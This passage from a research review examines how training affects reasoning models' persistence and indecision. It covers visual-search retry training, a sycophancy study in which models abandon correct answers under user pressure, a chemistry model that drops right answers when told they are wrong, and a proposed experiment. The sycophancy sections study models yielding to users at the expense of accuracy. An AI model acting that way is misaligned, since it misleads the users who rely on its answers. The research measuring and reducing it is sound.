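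Accuracy on the hardest questions rose to 66.0%. It reached 59.4% when unsolved questions got extra attempts from scratch, and 52.8% when the ordinarily trained model had to use all its zooms. Looking further evidently helps more when the model has learned to use what it has already seen. Without training to decide whether to accept an answer, accuracy over all difficulty levels fell from 70.3% to 66.6%.

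Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled what the models did in each trace.

| Behaviour | Before training | Ordinary training | Persistence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops too early | 29.2% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| Notices an error or contradiction | 6.2% | 5.7% | 64.9% |
| Changes strategy successfully | 2.5% | 5.1% | 49.1% |
| Revisits a region for no gain | 5.1% | 1.9% | 63.2% |
| Repeats a failed action | 3.7% | 1.6% | 45.2% |
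| Fails to recover | 9.9% | 2.9% | 26.5% |

Persistence and the recognition of failure rose together, probably because the method trained both. Each forced retry left the unhelpful views visible to the model, so it could learn to look elsewhere, and the accept-or-retry task taught it to tell good answers from bad. But the increase in recognition may be partly an artefact. Whenever the test-time check triggers a retry, the software adds the sentence about lacking decisive evidence to the trace, and the judge may have counted that as the model noticing a problem. Longer traces also give every behaviour in the table more chances to occur.

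The last three rows show what the training made worse. The model revisited the same regions in most traces, even though the reward penalised nearly identical zooms, and it repeated failed actions in almost half. Repeating a failed action resembles overcommitment, so training against one form of overcommitment, settling too early, seems to have encouraged another. Sarch and colleagues did not count how often the model dropped a right answer, which could happen whenever the retry check rejected one. The published results for VAPO, the perception reward for image models, do not include this count either.

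### When resisting pressure and updating conflict

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both how often a model abandons a right answer and how often it keeps a wrong one, though in replies to a user rather than within a reasoning trace. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In one condition, the model has answered correctly, and the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. The model should keep its answer. In the other condition, the model has answered wrongly and should change its answer after receiving a note with evidence for the right one.

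They used preference training on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model to resist pressure, one to update on evidence, and one to do both. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B on two of the four sets of questions. Lower yielding and higher updating are better.

| Trained to | Yielding, fact checking | Updating, fact checking | Yielding, obscure facts | Updating, obscure facts |
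|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Update on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On fact checking, the model trained to resist pressure also became less responsive to evidence. Across all the models and question sets, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse, sometimes by only a few points. The four cases in which training didn't reduce yielding all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with.

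But the right half of the table shows no conflict, and training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in nine of 16 cases. If a justified update counts as a hit and an unjustified surrender as a false alarm, Llama's signal-detection sensitivity on fact checking was about −0.5 before training, about −0.8 after training against pressure alone, and about +0.5 after training on both. These values are approximate because the starting rates come from a different portion of the questions. Training against pressure mostly made the model less willing to change its mind, while the mixed examples taught it something about when to do so.

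Ma and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that drive yielding and updating. These parts overlapped substantially, and the activation directions associated with the two behaviours were positively aligned. This would explain why reducing one behaviour often reduces the other. When they separated the two directions before adjusting the activations, control became slightly more selective, but only in some models. A shared mechanism may therefore make it harder to train the two behaviours separately, but the trade-off may still be avoidable.

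Overcommitment and indecision can both be serious in the same model. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model learned first from a larger model's explanations, then from its own correct attempts, and finally through preference training. When the researchers told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage of training, compared with 3% to 6% after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers.

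The 6% figure is weak evidence of overcommitment. A reaction has many conceivable products, and a model that replaces one wrong molecule with another has given up its original answer. It may lack the knowledge to find the right one. The chat software had also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the model could review only its final answer.

The loss of right answers is more informative, and it grew with training. Accuracy rose from 31.0% after the first stage to 42.8% after the last, but the loss when the model was told "incorrect" rose from 3.7 to 9.2 points. The preference training compared right answers with wrong ones and never showed the model how to respond to a challenge. Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize that the model has not learned when and how to revise.

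### A choice without its reason

The chemistry model's training material may explain part of this. The larger model that wrote the explanations could see the correct product, so it did not need to consider and reject alternatives. Only 11% of its explanations contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". The small model used such phrases in every trace before training, but in only 13% afterwards. Asking it to consider alternatives more than doubled that rate but did not improve its accuracy.

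*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* studies this kind of training in a simpler setting. The task is to find the value of a variable defined by a chain of sums, such as *m* = *n* + 12 and *k* = *m* + 3. Two chains start from the same variable and only one leads to the target, so the first step is to choose between them. One set of worked solutions starts on the correct chain without explaining why. Another works backwards from the target, which avoids the choice.

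Models trained on the solutions that began with an unexplained choice got better at answering correctly in one attempt. But with many attempts per problem, the chance that at least one was correct rose at first and then fell during training. The models had become highly confident in whichever branch they took, right or wrong. Reordering the equations in a problem could change their choice, so they had apparently learned to choose by irrelevant cues.

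The researchers then added one line before the first step. It listed the variables that the target depends on, traced back to the fork, and named the branch to take. With this line, a model with half a billion parameters reached 93% in one attempt and almost 100% in eight, and kept that level to the end of training. Writing the line makes the model work out which branch is right before it commits to one.

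A similar experiment compared two training sets, each with equal numbers of solutions written in ordinary language and in code. The models' solutions stayed varied when every problem appeared with both kinds. When each problem appeared with only one kind, the models became increasingly certain of a single method for each problem and could no longer solve some problems they could previously solve given repeated attempts.

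These experiments measured variety across separate attempts, and a model with varied attempts may still be unable to recover within any one of them. But they suggest what to look for in the other training data. The data in *SteadyThought* shows that continuing with an idea was right but doesn't explain why the idea was promising, and it includes no cases where the right choice was to abandon it. DASH marks which stretches led to right answers, also without explaining why. The accept-or-retry task in visual search gives no written reasons either, but it includes both cases where accepting is right and cases where retrying is right, so the same response can't be right every time.

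### The missing trial

None of these studies trains separate models against overcommitment and indecision within a trace and then measures both failures in each model. The design of Ma and colleagues would need little change to do this. Starting from one reasoning model, researchers would train one version on examples in which staying with an idea was right, another on examples in which abandoning it was right, and a third on an equal mixture. A fourth version, the control, would get the same amount of ordinary training.

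*SteadyThought* already produces most of the material needed for training examples that favor switching. It discards a thought if the forced continuation fails, and in some of those cases the original trace must have switched and reached the right answer. Researchers could use these cases as examples, but one failed continuation is poor evidence against a thought, because even a thought that works half the time will often fail on a single try. It would be better to sample perhaps 16 continuations that stay with the thought and 16 that leave it, and keep only the thoughts for which one choice does clearly better. The preferred text should also be about as long as the rejected text on average, or the models may learn mainly to be brief.

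Each version would then continue from two sets of unfinished traces. Each trace in the first set is based on a wrong hypothesis but already contains a result that rules it out. The overcommitment rate is the share of continuations that still end with that hypothesis. Each trace in the second set is based on the right hypothesis and contains no evidence against it. The indecision rate is the share of continuations that drop it and either end with another hypothesis or reach no conclusion. The light puzzles from the section on agents would suit this test. Some traces should break off in the middle of a thought, where leaving the thought is harder than at the switch points used in *SteadyThought*. The token limit should be high enough that few continuations reach it.

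The competing accounts predict different results.

| Trained on | One scale | Two separate faults | One shared skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | Less indecision, more overcommitment | Less indecision only | Less of both, if the examples improve judgement |
| Leaving | Less overcommitment, more indecision | Less overcommitment only | Less of both, if the examples improve judgement |
| A mixture | Little change in either | Less of both | Less of both |

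Training on the mixture alone could not distinguish separate faults from a shared skill, so the trial also needs the one-sided versions. In the experiments on user pressure, one-sided training often produced the pattern expected from a single scale, but mixed training often improved both behaviours, which a single scale can't explain. The recovery test in *SteadyThought* suggests a shared skill, but its token limit makes that result uncertain.

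The trial would have to be much larger than most of the tests described so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overcommitment from 30% to 35%, researchers would need about 1,400 independent starting points for each version. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and repeated attempts at one problem are not independent. Researchers would also have to train each version several times, because a difference of a few points between two single runs could be due to chance in training.

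To test the lesson of the forks, a fifth version could be trained on the same mixture, with a sentence added before each choice stating which result supports the current idea or counts against it. If it made fewer errors of both kinds than the version trained on the plain mixture, it would have learned something from the written reasons that examples of good choices alone did not teach.
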